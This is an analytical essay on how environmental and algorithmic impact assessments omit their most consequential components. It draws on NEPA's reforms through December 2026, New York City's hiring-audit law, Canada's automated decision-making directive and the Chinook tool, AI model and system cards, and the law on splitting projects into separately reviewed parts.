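# Why impact assessments leave out the part that matters, and how AI documentation rules can prevent it

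## What impact assessments and AI documentation are meant to do

An impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects on people or their surroundings, which an organisation carries out before deciding whether to go ahead. In 1969, the US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which made such studies compulsory for federal agencies. Governments and firms have since copied the idea many times. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) finds versions of it in privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing, police technology and, in Canada, decisions that public bodies hand over to algorithms. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish related documents about their own products, such as "model cards" and "system cards".

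According to Selbst, impact assessments should make builders think about effects early, while changes are still easy to make, and leave a record of what the builders decided and why, which the public and lawmakers can use later. Selbst considers them suited to cases where effects are hard to measure, where the builders know most but have too little incentive to find out more, and where outsiders cannot get the information in any other way. An omission is serious in these cases because outsiders cannot easily discover the missing part for themselves.

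### False statements, shallow analysis and missing parts

Suppose an agency must decide whether to permit an access road to a new mine. Its assessment could fail because the agency writes that the road crosses no wetland when it crosses two, or because it covers the wetlands in one vague sentence. The assessment could also fail even if everything in it is accurate and careful, because the agency describes the road and the wetlands in detail but leaves out the mine, which will cause most of the damage.

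The mine is the *consequential component*, meaning the part of a project or AI system that accounts for most of its expected harm, or whose disclosure could change the decision. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the road has a 90 percent chance of causing damage with a severity of 4, and the mine has a 10 percent chance of poisoning a water supply, with a severity of 200. The road's expected harm is 3.6 and the mine's is 20, so an assessment of the road alone covers about 15 percent of the total, even if every figure in it is right.

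The second half of the definition covers components that the arithmetic misses. A protected plant beside the road might add almost nothing to the total, but if another law forbids destroying it, one line about the plant could stop the road. The arithmetic also assumes that each part does its harm alone, which is often untrue of software. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) discuss BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combines several models with safety classifiers, which depend on feedback from users and paid testers. They argue that documenting each classifier separately would not help anyone understand how the chatbot fails. In such a system, the consequential component may be a connection between two parts, which an author who documents the parts one at a time will miss.

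A surveyor can catch a false statement by walking the route, and a specialist can spot a shallow analysis by reading it. Close reading rarely reveals that an assessment's boundary is too narrow, because the reader has to learn about the mine from another source. The omission can also be honest, since the agency may have no authority over the mine or another office may be handling it. Penalties for lying and standards of scientific quality therefore do little to prevent this failure, which is the focus of what follows.

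### What NEPA requires

NEPA applies when a federal agency proposes a "major federal action", which can mean building something, paying for it or permitting a private company to build it. Selbst notes that the private sector has been involved in impact assessments, through permits and funding, for as long as the government has. The agency must study the environmental effects before it acts, and its statement on those effects must "accompany the proposal through the existing agency review processes" (marked-up statute in Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

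How much study an action gets depends on which of three levels the agency puts it in:

- A **categorical exclusion** covers a class of actions that the agency, or Congress, has decided in advance normally has no significant effect. An action in the class needs neither of the two studies below.
- An **environmental assessment** (EA) is a shorter study for cases where significance is in doubt. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), which closes the matter, or in a decision to write the full study.
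- An **environmental impact statement** (EIS) is the full study, for actions with significant effects. It must cover the foreseeable effects, the harm that the agency cannot avoid, and the alternatives, including doing nothing.

*How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) reports that NEPA affects more than 100,000 federal actions a year and that only a small share need a full statement. The choice of review level therefore determines how closely anyone examines most projects.

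NEPA governs only procedure, so an agency may find that a project will do great damage, record that finding and approve the project anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, finishing a review neither grants nor denies approval, and other laws generally govern the permit itself. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Omissions are therefore more serious under NEPA than under an ordinary pollution law. A factory that leaves a chemical out of its paperwork is still subject to the legal limit on that chemical, whereas NEPA sets no such limit and offers no protection other than information.

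Information can still change a decision, because officials learn something or because the public does. Mehta and colleagues draw on a 1976 study by the political scientists Paul Friesema and Paul Culhane, who found that the duty to answer every public comment opened up agencies that were used to deciding in private. One statement from 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. But Friesema and Culhane also found, when the law was still new, that officials studied effects piecemeal, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that the statements came to justify projects when they should have held agencies to account.

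### The law as of December 2026

NEPA has changed a great deal since 2023, and most accounts of it are now out of date.

Congress made the first large amendments in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling. Section 321 narrowed the effects that agencies must consider, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *How Does the Fiscal Responsibility Act Reform Permitting and Environmental Review?* (2023). It also set page limits, and deadlines of two years for a full statement and one year for an environmental assessment. The median statement took 2.2 years in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020, according to *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from law professors to the House of Representatives. The professors offered the figure as evidence that the law needed no further cuts.

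Since 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, an office in the White House, had issued regulations on how every agency must apply the statute. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump ordered the council to rescind them and offer nonbinding guidance instead, as the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects* recounts. The withdrawal took effect that April. In May, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that courts owe agencies substantial deference on what an impact statement covers.

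Each agency now follows its own procedures, which are still changing. Biodiesel Magazine's *USDA finalizes historic regulatory reform in National Environmental Policy Act final rule* reports that the Department of Agriculture merged seven sets of regulations into one. Guillén (2026) reports in *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it called "minor changes" to its procedures in June 2026. An early change that directly affects what assessments leave out came in June 2025, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission dropped its requirement to analyse cumulative effects, meaning the combined effect of a project and everything else that burdens the same place. Waters observes that the pollution remains even if no one analyses it.

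The largest change is only days old. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) records. The act limits the kinds of federal action that trigger a review and exempts more types of project, according to the summary of the Senate-passed text in LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025). The House accepted that text unchanged. Most of the attention has gone to the courts. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) sets out the new rules, which took effect at signing:

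- Challengers have 150 days to sue, where they used to have up to six years.
- Only someone who raised the issue during the public comment period, and who alleges direct harm, may sue. This applies to projects whose comment period falls after the signing.
- A court that finds a review defective can only send it back for correction, and the project may go ahead in the meantime. Vacatur, a court order cancelling the approval, is no longer available for a NEPA violation.

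Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures again, so the versions of 2025 and 2026 are temporary too.

The case for the act rests on project delays. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute review of 387 appeals court cases decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation still delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Supporters can fairly ask what the public gained from the delay. But the win rate covers only reviews that went to court. It doesn't measure how many agencies wrote fuller studies because they expected to be sued, and that effect could well be larger.

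Opponents think the incentive is now gone. Bookbinder's memo on the bill as introduced, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), argues that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews once a bad review no longer puts the project at risk. But Bookbinder concedes that judges had already grown reluctant to cancel permits, because an agency that redoes its study usually reaches the same result. This weakens the contrast between the incentive before the bill and after it. Bookbinder's later memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), points to a clause that lets agencies disregard research that appears after they announce a review. If that clause survived into the final text, an agency may lawfully leave out a danger that scientists discover while it is still writing the review.

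Nobody yet knows how agencies will behave under the new act. NEPA is useful as evidence because of its fifty years of cases, but courts could cancel an approval during those years, so any rule that worked then did so while agencies faced that threat.

### Where the AI documents came from

One branch of AI documentation is openly modeled on environmental review. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published Reisman, Schultz and colleagues' *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, a framework for public agencies that use automated systems to make decisions about people. The institute describes it as "similar to an environmental impact assessment". Agencies would assess their own systems, tell the public about them, invite comments and let outside researchers examine them. The people affected could then judge whether the use was acceptable at all.

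Canada was the first national government to adopt a form of AI impact assessment, in a directive that took effect in 2019. A federal department that wants to automate an administrative decision must fill in a questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards apply. Mehta and colleagues examined a completed questionnaire for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. Many of the questions allowed only a yes or a no, including whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The form covered the general type of data the system used but little about its design. The researchers suspected that the exercise might work mainly as a rubber stamp, though a single form is weak evidence about a whole programme. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in 2024 to write impact assessments for their riskier uses of AI, and repeated the instruction in a replacement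 memorandum in April 2025.

Machine-learning researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as short documents to accompany trained models. In a model card, the developer states what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. The paper's best-known example is a card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, with error rates broken down by age and gender. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden any group for which the classifier worked badly, so the card remedied one kind of omission. However, a model card describes the model at one moment and does not cover any product someone later builds around it.

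System cards extend the idea to the risks of large general-purpose models. OpenAI published an influential one with GPT-4 in March 2023. It described what outside experts found when they tried to make the model misbehave, and compared answers from an early version with those from the released version. A system card is longer than a model card and covers dangers and safeguards as well as test scores. Despite its name, it doesn't always cover the product around the model, because the developer decides how much of the system to include.

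Mehta and colleagues think that model cards and government assessments fail in opposite ways. A model card gives technical detail about one part of a system but doesn't describe the whole. The Canadian and Chinese assessments cover effects on society but include little about the design that might produce them. Neither shows the link between a design choice and the harm it leads to. In China, companies must file descriptions of certain algorithms with the government. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo, and judged that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part contained.

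The table compares a full environmental statement with the two AI documents most similar to it. The last column follows the Canadian directive, and other governments' rules differ.

| | Environmental impact statement | System card | AI impact assessment (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The federal agency that decides on the project, or the applicant under its supervision | The developer | The department that will use the system |
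| What triggers it | A major federal action with significant environmental effects | Usually the developer's own choice to release a model; in some places, a law | A plan to automate an administrative decision |
| When it is due | Before the decision | Usually at release | Before the system goes into use, with updates when its function or scope changes |
| Who may comment | Other agencies and the public | Nobody has a formal right to | The public can read it, but there is no general comment period |
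| Who can challenge it | People who raised the issue in comments and allege direct harm, within 150 days | Usually nobody; a regulator where a law applies | No separate route; people can contest the decision made about them |

### Where the comparison is weak

The clearest difference between environmental impact statements and AI documentation is legal force. NEPA binds public agencies, and citizens can sue an agency over a poor statement. Many AI documents are voluntary, and a developer that leaves something out may face only criticism. The December 2026 act narrowed this gap by weakening the environmental statement, but did not close it, because a court can still order an agency to redo the work.

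The documents also differ in whose decision they inform. An environmental statement goes to an official who has not yet decided whether to approve the project. A system card usually appears on the day of release, after the company has decided to release the model. The company already knew the card's contents when it made that decision. Customers, regulators and other researchers still have decisions to make, such as whether to connect the model to a hospital's records. For them, a component is consequential if knowing about it would change what they do. A developer thinking only about its own release could miss such a component in good faith.

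A dam stays roughly as its engineers drew it, but a developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its filters within weeks, so a card that was complete at release can go out of date. Mehta and colleagues favour documents that change with the system, and discuss a format called Reward Reports, in which designers state what they expect the system to do, check those expectations after release, and log every modification. They admit that the format cannot yet track performance continuously. Construction also brings change over time, since traffic grows on a finished road and towns spread along it. But anyone can trace a road's route on a map, and an outsider who suspects that it leads to a mine can go and look, while few people outside an AI company can make a comparable check.

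Despite these differences, the two kinds of document are most alike in who writes them. Selbst worries mainly that the firms building the technology will carry out algorithmic assessments, because only they have the knowledge to do so. An agency that writes an environmental statement on a project it hopes to approve is in much the same position. In both cases the author knows the project best, has reasons to want it to go ahead, and has a large say in what the assessment covers.

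## Who decides what an assessment covers

In most assessment systems, the organisation that wants a project also describes it, decides how much study it needs and writes the study. Even if it does all of this honestly, each step involves a choice, and the option that leaves more out is usually cheaper and faster.

### Four choices on the way to a finished document

Suppose an agency favours the mine road. It first has to say what the project is. It must account for an expected harm of 3.6 if it describes an access road, or 23.6 if it describes a mine with a road to it. The description also limits the alternatives, because those to a road are other routes, while those to a mine include leaving the ore in the ground. Courts have tests for what counts as a single project, but they apply them only when someone sues.

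The agency then picks the level of review. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) reports that a categorical exclusion takes days or weeks, while a full statement may take two years, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex. An exclusion also normally spares the agency a round of public comment. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per full statement between 2003 and 2012.

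Next, the agency chooses what to measure and what to compare it with. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that nobody observes an impact directly. An assessor estimates the difference between the world with the project and an imagined world without it. If the agency assumes that the company would open the mine anyway, using an old track, the mine's damage appears in both worlds and drops out of the difference. The agency can then discuss the mine at length and still report that the road adds nothing to the mine's effects.

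Finally, the agency writes the assessment, or supervises an applicant who writes it, and one of the agency's own officials accepts the result. Outsiders who comment on the draft are mostly commenting on a scope the agency set months earlier.

### How NEPA reviews divide

The only figures for the whole US government are old estimates. In 2014, GAO reported that the Council on Environmental Quality estimated that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews were exclusions, less than 5 percent were environmental assessments and less than 1 percent were full statements. GAO could not check the estimate because most agencies did not routinely count their exclusions or environmental assessments.

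In a newer count, Zapatka and Landau analysed a public collection of NEPA documents, most of them from 2000 to 2025, and found that 91 percent of 31,508 energy-related reviews were exclusions. The share was 96 percent at the Department of Energy and 87 percent at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. Those two agencies supplied nearly 98 percent of the reviews, so the overall figure mostly reflects their practice rather than the whole government's.

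An agency judges its own work twice before it excludes a project from assessment. It first defines a category of actions to exclude, citing past actions of the same kind that did little damage. Later, its staff decide that a particular project belongs in the category and that no unusual circumstance, such as an endangered species on the site, disqualifies it.

Federal agencies do many small things, and a full study of each would waste public money, so a high share of exclusions is not evidence of abuse. Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a fuller review, as one would expect if agencies sorted projects honestly. But they warn that a few major projects can outweigh a large number of minor ones. Their count implies about 28,700 exclusions. If one in a thousand of those was wrong, that would be about 29 projects, too few to noticeably change the percentage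 but enough to matter a great deal if one of them was large. The Macondo oil well, which blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had gone ahead under an exclusion. Outsiders would have to read the individual decisions to find such cases in advance, and Zapatka and Landau recommend that every agency publish them.

### Findings that depend on a promise

An agency that finds a significant effect during a short assessment can avoid writing a full statement. It can add measures to reduce the effect, assume that someone will carry them out, and conclude that the remaining effect is not significant. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact. The agency saves the cost of the full study, and the public may get a better project because the company has agreed to measures it would not otherwise have taken.

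The weak point is the assumption that the safeguard will be installed and maintained. Suppose a waterproof liner under the mine's waste heap would cut the chance of poisoning the water supply from 10 percent to 1 percent, and so the expected harm from 20 to 2. Suppose also that anything above 10 counts as significant, though NEPA sets no such number. An agency that treats the liner as certain calculates an expected harm of 2 and doesn't prepare a full statement. If there is only an even chance that the company will install the liner and keep it sound, the expected harm is 11, and the mine needs a full statement.

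If nobody checks that the liner was installed, the finding stands even if it wasn't, and the mine operates without either the liner or the study that would have been required without it. This can happen even though every sentence in the assessment was reasonable when the agency wrote it. An agency can guard against this by making the liner a condition of the permit, so that it can penalise the company for not installing it. But NEPA does not require anyone to carry out mitigation, as the Supreme Court explained in *Robertson*, a case about a full statement. The Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies in 2011 to monitor the measures they relied on, and in 2024 it turned that advice into a regulation. The regulation ended with the rest of the council's rules in April 2025, so each agency now decides whether to keep such a duty in its own procedures.

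The December 2026 act makes it harder to use a late discovery to challenge a review. If a liner leaks in its third year, the 150 days for challenging the review will have run out long before. How often such promises fail nationally is unknown, and agencies have not routinely counted even the assessments that contain them.

### New York's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The employer decides whether its software falls under the law and therefore needs an audit, even though the independent auditor is meant to keep employers from assessing their own tools.

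Whether the law applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the software's output. It applies if the employer relies on that output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If two companies buy the same program for ranking applicants, the one that treats the ranking as the main factor needs an audit, while the one whose recruiters give it the same weight as an interview does not. Applicants have no way to tell how much weight a company gives the ranking.

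Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

Wright and colleagues leave open whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may not have heard of the law or may still have been looking for an auditor. Some might have sent their notices by email, or posted an audit where the students did not find it. Others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can count the employers that complied but not those that failed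 to.

Employers had good reasons not to publish an audit. The researchers calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might give the plaintiffs evidence. These incentives may also explain why the published results look so good. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96 percent of the ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

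Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but some of this software doesn't score or rank people. The gap between the two figures therefore overstates the number of missing audits.

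The audits that were published were also incomplete, partly because some applicants did not state their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and 2 of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the ratio falls to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push the real tools' ratios below 0.8 in this way.

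Pooling data from different jobs can also hide a problem. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each type of job. If all four groups of applicants are the same size, the combined ratio is 1. On this point, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance, whose worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

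A regulator could in principle have caught some of this. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

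The 17 problems all came from employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. Reading published audits more closely cannot identify employers that decided it did not. The department relies on complaints, but applicants rarely know what software was used to assess them. Gerchick and colleagues also cite earlier research on the public comments showing that industry lobbying, including by employers, shaped the law's definition of which tools count.

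### Canada's questionnaire and the tools that assist

Canada's rules for federal departments leave less room for this, at least on paper. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this even where an officer makes the final decision, so a program that summarises an applicant's file for the officer counts. Exempt systems include those that only automate calculations or follow rules fixed in legislation, research projects, national security systems, and anything built before April 2020 that the department has not significantly modified.

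The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for the assessment. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its scoring resembles a mitigated finding under NEPA. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15 percent, which can move a system with a raw score of 55 percent from the third of four impact levels to the second. Systems at the second level may decide cases without a human, so a department's own answers about its safeguards can remove the requirement for human involvement, which is one of the strongest safeguards.

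All of this applies only once a department has accepted that its software is covered. The best-known dispute concerns Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel that shows immigration officers the main facts of a visa application on one screen. The immigration department (IRCC) reported that Chinook made overseas offices 18 to 30 percent more efficient. In *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, IRCC insisted that the tool contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Elsewhere, the department calls it a "processing aid".

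The directive could apply to Chinook even without AI, because it also covers simple rule-based software. The scope guide lists "presenting information from multiple sources to an officer" among the uses covered. Chinook also has a module that alerts officers to keywords their colleagues have entered to flag suspicious trends or applications that deserve quick treatment. IRCC doesn't release the keywords because it says fraudsters would exploit them. The case against coverage is that Chinook takes an applicant's details from a single government database, and experienced officers choose the keywords. A careful official could classify the tool either way, but the department that depends on it made the initial decision.

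Under pressure from two parliamentary committee reports, IRCC agreed to carry out an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook. The February 2024 briefing still gave the expected completion date as fall 2023, which had already passed. According to the same briefing, the Federal Court held that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant and that only the reasonableness of the decision matters, which is little help to applicants who want to know how the tool arranged their files.

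Two counts of government AI tools found few completed assessments. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, compiled a list of 303 automated tools from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Federal agencies used 95 percent of them. Only 4 percent of the 303 had a public government assessment, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). Das and colleagues then studied all 409 systems in the official AI register that Canada opened in November 2025, and again found few completed assessments and no entry under the name Chinook.

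Like New York's 5 percent, the 4 percent is not a rate of lawbreaking. Many of the tools help staff to search, translate or draft, and need no assessment. IRCC also told Parliament, in IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), that it had published more assessments than any other department and received a perfect score for compliance. But a department can follow every rule for the tools it counts as covered and still wrongly class another tool as not covered.

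### Two theories of self-assessment

Selbst attributes such results to the institutions that carry out the assessments. A company's staff interpret a legal duty through the company's own habits and priorities. Selbst therefore expects assessments to improve a system's design only in organisations that feel a social obligation, since those that merely want to comply will do the paperwork and leave the design unchanged. Selbst still thinks the paperwork is worth having, because lawmakers who regulate without it lack some of the information they need.

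New York's experience counts against Selbst's hope that assessments will provide evidence. Even a badly completed form leaves a record, but a reluctant employer may leave none if it decides the law doesn't apply to it. The argument therefore seems to require a threshold for coverage that companies can't set themselves. Selbst concedes that private firms can seriously undermine this kind of shared regulation.

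Metcalf and colleagues distinguish harms, which happen to particular people, from "impacts", the standard quantities that assessors record in place of harms. An environmental study, for instance, will estimate the pollutants in a river but not the illnesses of the people who drink from it. Whoever chooses these quantities decides which harms anyone will have to answer for. Holding an organisation to account also requires what the researchers call a forum, a separate body that can judge the organisation's account and demand changes. An organisation that serves as its own forum can gradually decide for itself what the law means.

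Their main example is a report that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar, where critics accused it of helping to spread hatred before about 650,000 Rohingya refugees fled to Bangladesh. The consultants followed the United Nations' guidelines and recorded impacts on rights such as security and privacy. One was that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook did remove a number of military accounts after the report and a public outcry.

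The case shows how a standard method can miss an enormous harm, but it is weaker evidence of self-interest because Facebook did not invent the categories. A companion essay, *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (Moss, Singh and colleagues, 2021), argues that the worst outcome is for companies to choose the metrics, and that letting them measure themselves is less dangerous. New York City avoided the worst outcome by prescribing the metric, the impact ratio. But employers could still decide whether anyone would calculate it, so who decides whether an assessment happens deserves at least as much attention as who chooses the metric.

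Outsiders do not always choose better proxy measures either. Metcalf and colleagues note that officially permitted levels of lead exposure turned out to harm children's learning and behaviour. They argue that every measure involves choices, and that the remedy is to keep measures close to real harms and to involve the people who would suffer those harms.

### Innocent explanations

Many omissions can be explained without assuming a motive. Some effects are hard to foresee, and Moss and colleagues accept that the harms of algorithms often emerge only once a system is in use. But if uncertainty were the only cause, we would expect some drafters to study too much and others too little. NEPA agencies do sometimes err on the side of doing more. By Zapatka and Landau's count, 35 percent of the energy-related full statements written since the 2023 reforms still run past 300 pages. A longer statement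 doesn't necessarily cover more effects, but agencies that expect a lawsuit plainly do not always choose the smallest effort. New York's employers faced little such pressure, and few published anything. Self-interest would explain this, but the same thing would happen if most of them had no software to audit.

A lack of expertise explains some of the other omissions. An engineer may know how a ranking program works but not how to study its effect on applicants, while a city official may have the opposite problem. But help was sometimes available. DLA Piper reports that the New York department didn't consult the city's own technology office when it judged possible violations, and didn't use the workbook meant for its reviews. In Canada, a central team advises departments on whether the directive applies to them.

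The strongest defence of the drafter is that every assessment has to stop somewhere. A study of the mine road cannot follow the ore into every product that contains it. Researchers who want broader assessments face the same problem, and Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* leaves open where an assessment's limits in space and time should lie. The essay describes the study of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the early 1970s, which covered effects on wildlife and ecology but did not fully examine how the pipeline and its construction workers would affect Inuit life. Social effects were harder to measure than ecological ones, which is an innocent reason for not examining them fully. But the Department of the Interior also wanted the oil, and the government used the study to justify construction.

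Both reasons can apply to the same boundary, so knowing the drafter's interests is rarely enough to condemn it. A written record of what the drafter left out, and why, would let a reader check the decision. An agency that publishes its exclusion decisions provides part of such a record. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to publish its decision that its software is outside the law, so nobody can later tell whether the employer decided carefully or for convenience.

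## Splitting a project into separately reviewed parts

An agency that can decide what a project includes can also split it into several projects. Lawyers call this segmentation. The agency reviews the parts separately, and nobody assesses their combined effect. What matters may be how the parts work together, as with the classifiers in BlenderBot 3.

### Divided harm and missing harm

Suppose a company plans a project in four parts, each of which would cause 3 units of harm on its own. Each pair of parts adds 1 more unit, perhaps because deer can walk around one clearing but not two. Four parts make six pairs, so the whole project causes (4 × 3) + (6 × 1) = 18 units. The reviewing agency writes a full study whenever it expects at least 10 units. It would therefore write one if it reviewed the whole project together, but not if it reviewed each part separately, because it would expect only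 3 units from each.

After the split, 12 of the 18 units are still recorded, 3 in each of the four reviews. A reader who collected the reviews could add these up and notice that the total exceeds 10. The other 6 units appear in no review, because each arises between two parts and every review covers only one.

The result also depends on where the company makes the cuts:

| How the company groups the four parts | Harm found by each review | Full study? | Harm that no review finds |
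|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 18 | Yes | 0 |
| Three together, one alone | 12 and 3 | Only for the group of three | 3 |
| Two pairs | 7 and 7 | No | 4 |
| One pair, two alone | 7, 3 and 3 | No | 5 |
| Each part alone | 3, 3, 3 and 3 | No | 6 |

Splitting a project in two is enough to avoid a full study. Splitting it into more parts leaves out more of the impact, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parts. If each part causes *h* units and each pair adds *k*, a project of *n* parts causes *nh* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2. With the same figures (*h* = 3 and *k* = 1), twenty parts cause 60 units individually and the pairs add another 190, but reviewers who assess each part separately still find only 3 units per part.

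If the parts arrive one at a time, the agency can keep a running total of their harm, which is roughly what an analysis of cumulative effects does. The total goes from 3 to 7, 12 and then 18, so it passes 10 at the third part. This counts all the harm, but by then the first two parts exist and the agency can no longer refuse or move them. If the agency counts only what each new part adds, it gets 3, 4, 5 and 6. These figures also include all the harm, but none reaches 10, so the agency never does a full study.

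Parts can also reduce each other's harm, as when two pipes share a trench. Separate reviews then overstate the total. Companies split projects for ordinary commercial reasons, such as raising money or finding customers one stage at a time, so a split doesn't prove evasion. The legal tests mostly depend on whether the parts belong together, not on why someone separated them.

### Tests for what belongs together

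The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations told agencies to study three kinds of related action together. Judge Harry Edwards (2014) quotes the definitions in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. One kind was "connected" actions. Actions qualified if one triggered another, if one could not proceed unless another came before or alongside it, or if they were "interdependent parts of a larger action" that justified them. These criteria concern whether actions depend on each other, not how much harm they do. Two quarries that operate independently but drain into the same stream would not be "connected", even if they did great damage together.

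The category of "cumulative actions" was meant for cases like the quarries. It covered proposals that, viewed together, "have cumulatively significant impacts". But an agency had to know something about the combined effect before it could tell whether it must study it, and an agency that had not looked could truthfully report seeing no sign of one. "Similar actions" only had to share a feature such as "common timing or geography", and agencies had wide discretion over whether to group them. The council dropped both categories when it rewrote the regulations in 2020.

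Courts developed their own questions about splitting projects, mostly in disputes over roads and railways. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed a separate review of a short subway line after planners had abandoned a longer one. The court reasoned that the short line had logical end points and "substantial independent utility", left alternatives open, and did not commit federal money to further sections.

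Independent utility means a part would be worth building even if nobody ever built the rest. Nearly anything has some use by itself, so much depends on how much use counts as "substantial". Logical end points are easy to find for a highway between two cities but hard to find for a highway within a city. In another 1987 case, about widening 16 miles of Interstate 270 in Maryland, 45 percent of the traffic neither started nor finished at the Washington Beltway. The judges concluded that the Beltway was no more natural an end point than the junction the planners had picked.

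When the council withdrew its regulations in April 2025, the 1978 definitions lost whatever binding force they still had. The court's four factors and the Federal Highway Administration's separate rule for roads did not depend on those definitions. The Supreme Court's decision in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) is older than the regulations and interprets the statute itself. It requires an agency to consider proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time and will have a cumulative or synergistic effect on a region.

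The rule from *Kleppe* covers only formal proposals that are before one agency at the same time. The Sierra Club had asked for one impact statement on coal development across the Northern Great Plains, and it lost because no agency had proposed a plan for the whole region. An agency can adopt a broader or weaker test in its own procedures. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has objected to the Army Corps of Engineers' new rule on this subject.

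### A road and the timber at the end of it

A case much like the mine road arose in Idaho in the early 1980s, when the US Forest Service planned a road to open the Jersey Jack area of the Nezperce National Forest to logging. According to a case summary of *Thomas v. Peterson*, the agency assessed the road by itself and found no significant impact. It then wrote another short assessment for each of two timber sales that would use the road. Neither covered the combined effects of the sales and the road.

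A local ranch owner, Harold Thomas, and others sued. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit found that loggers could not reach the timber without the road, and that the Forest Service would not have built the road without the timber. The agency argued that the timber sales were too uncertain to study. The court answered that if the sales were certain enough to justify building the road, they were certain enough to study along with it. This is a good argument in many settings because it uses the agency's own case for the project. An agency that counts timber sales as a benefit cannot then leave out their harm on the grounds that the sales are speculative.

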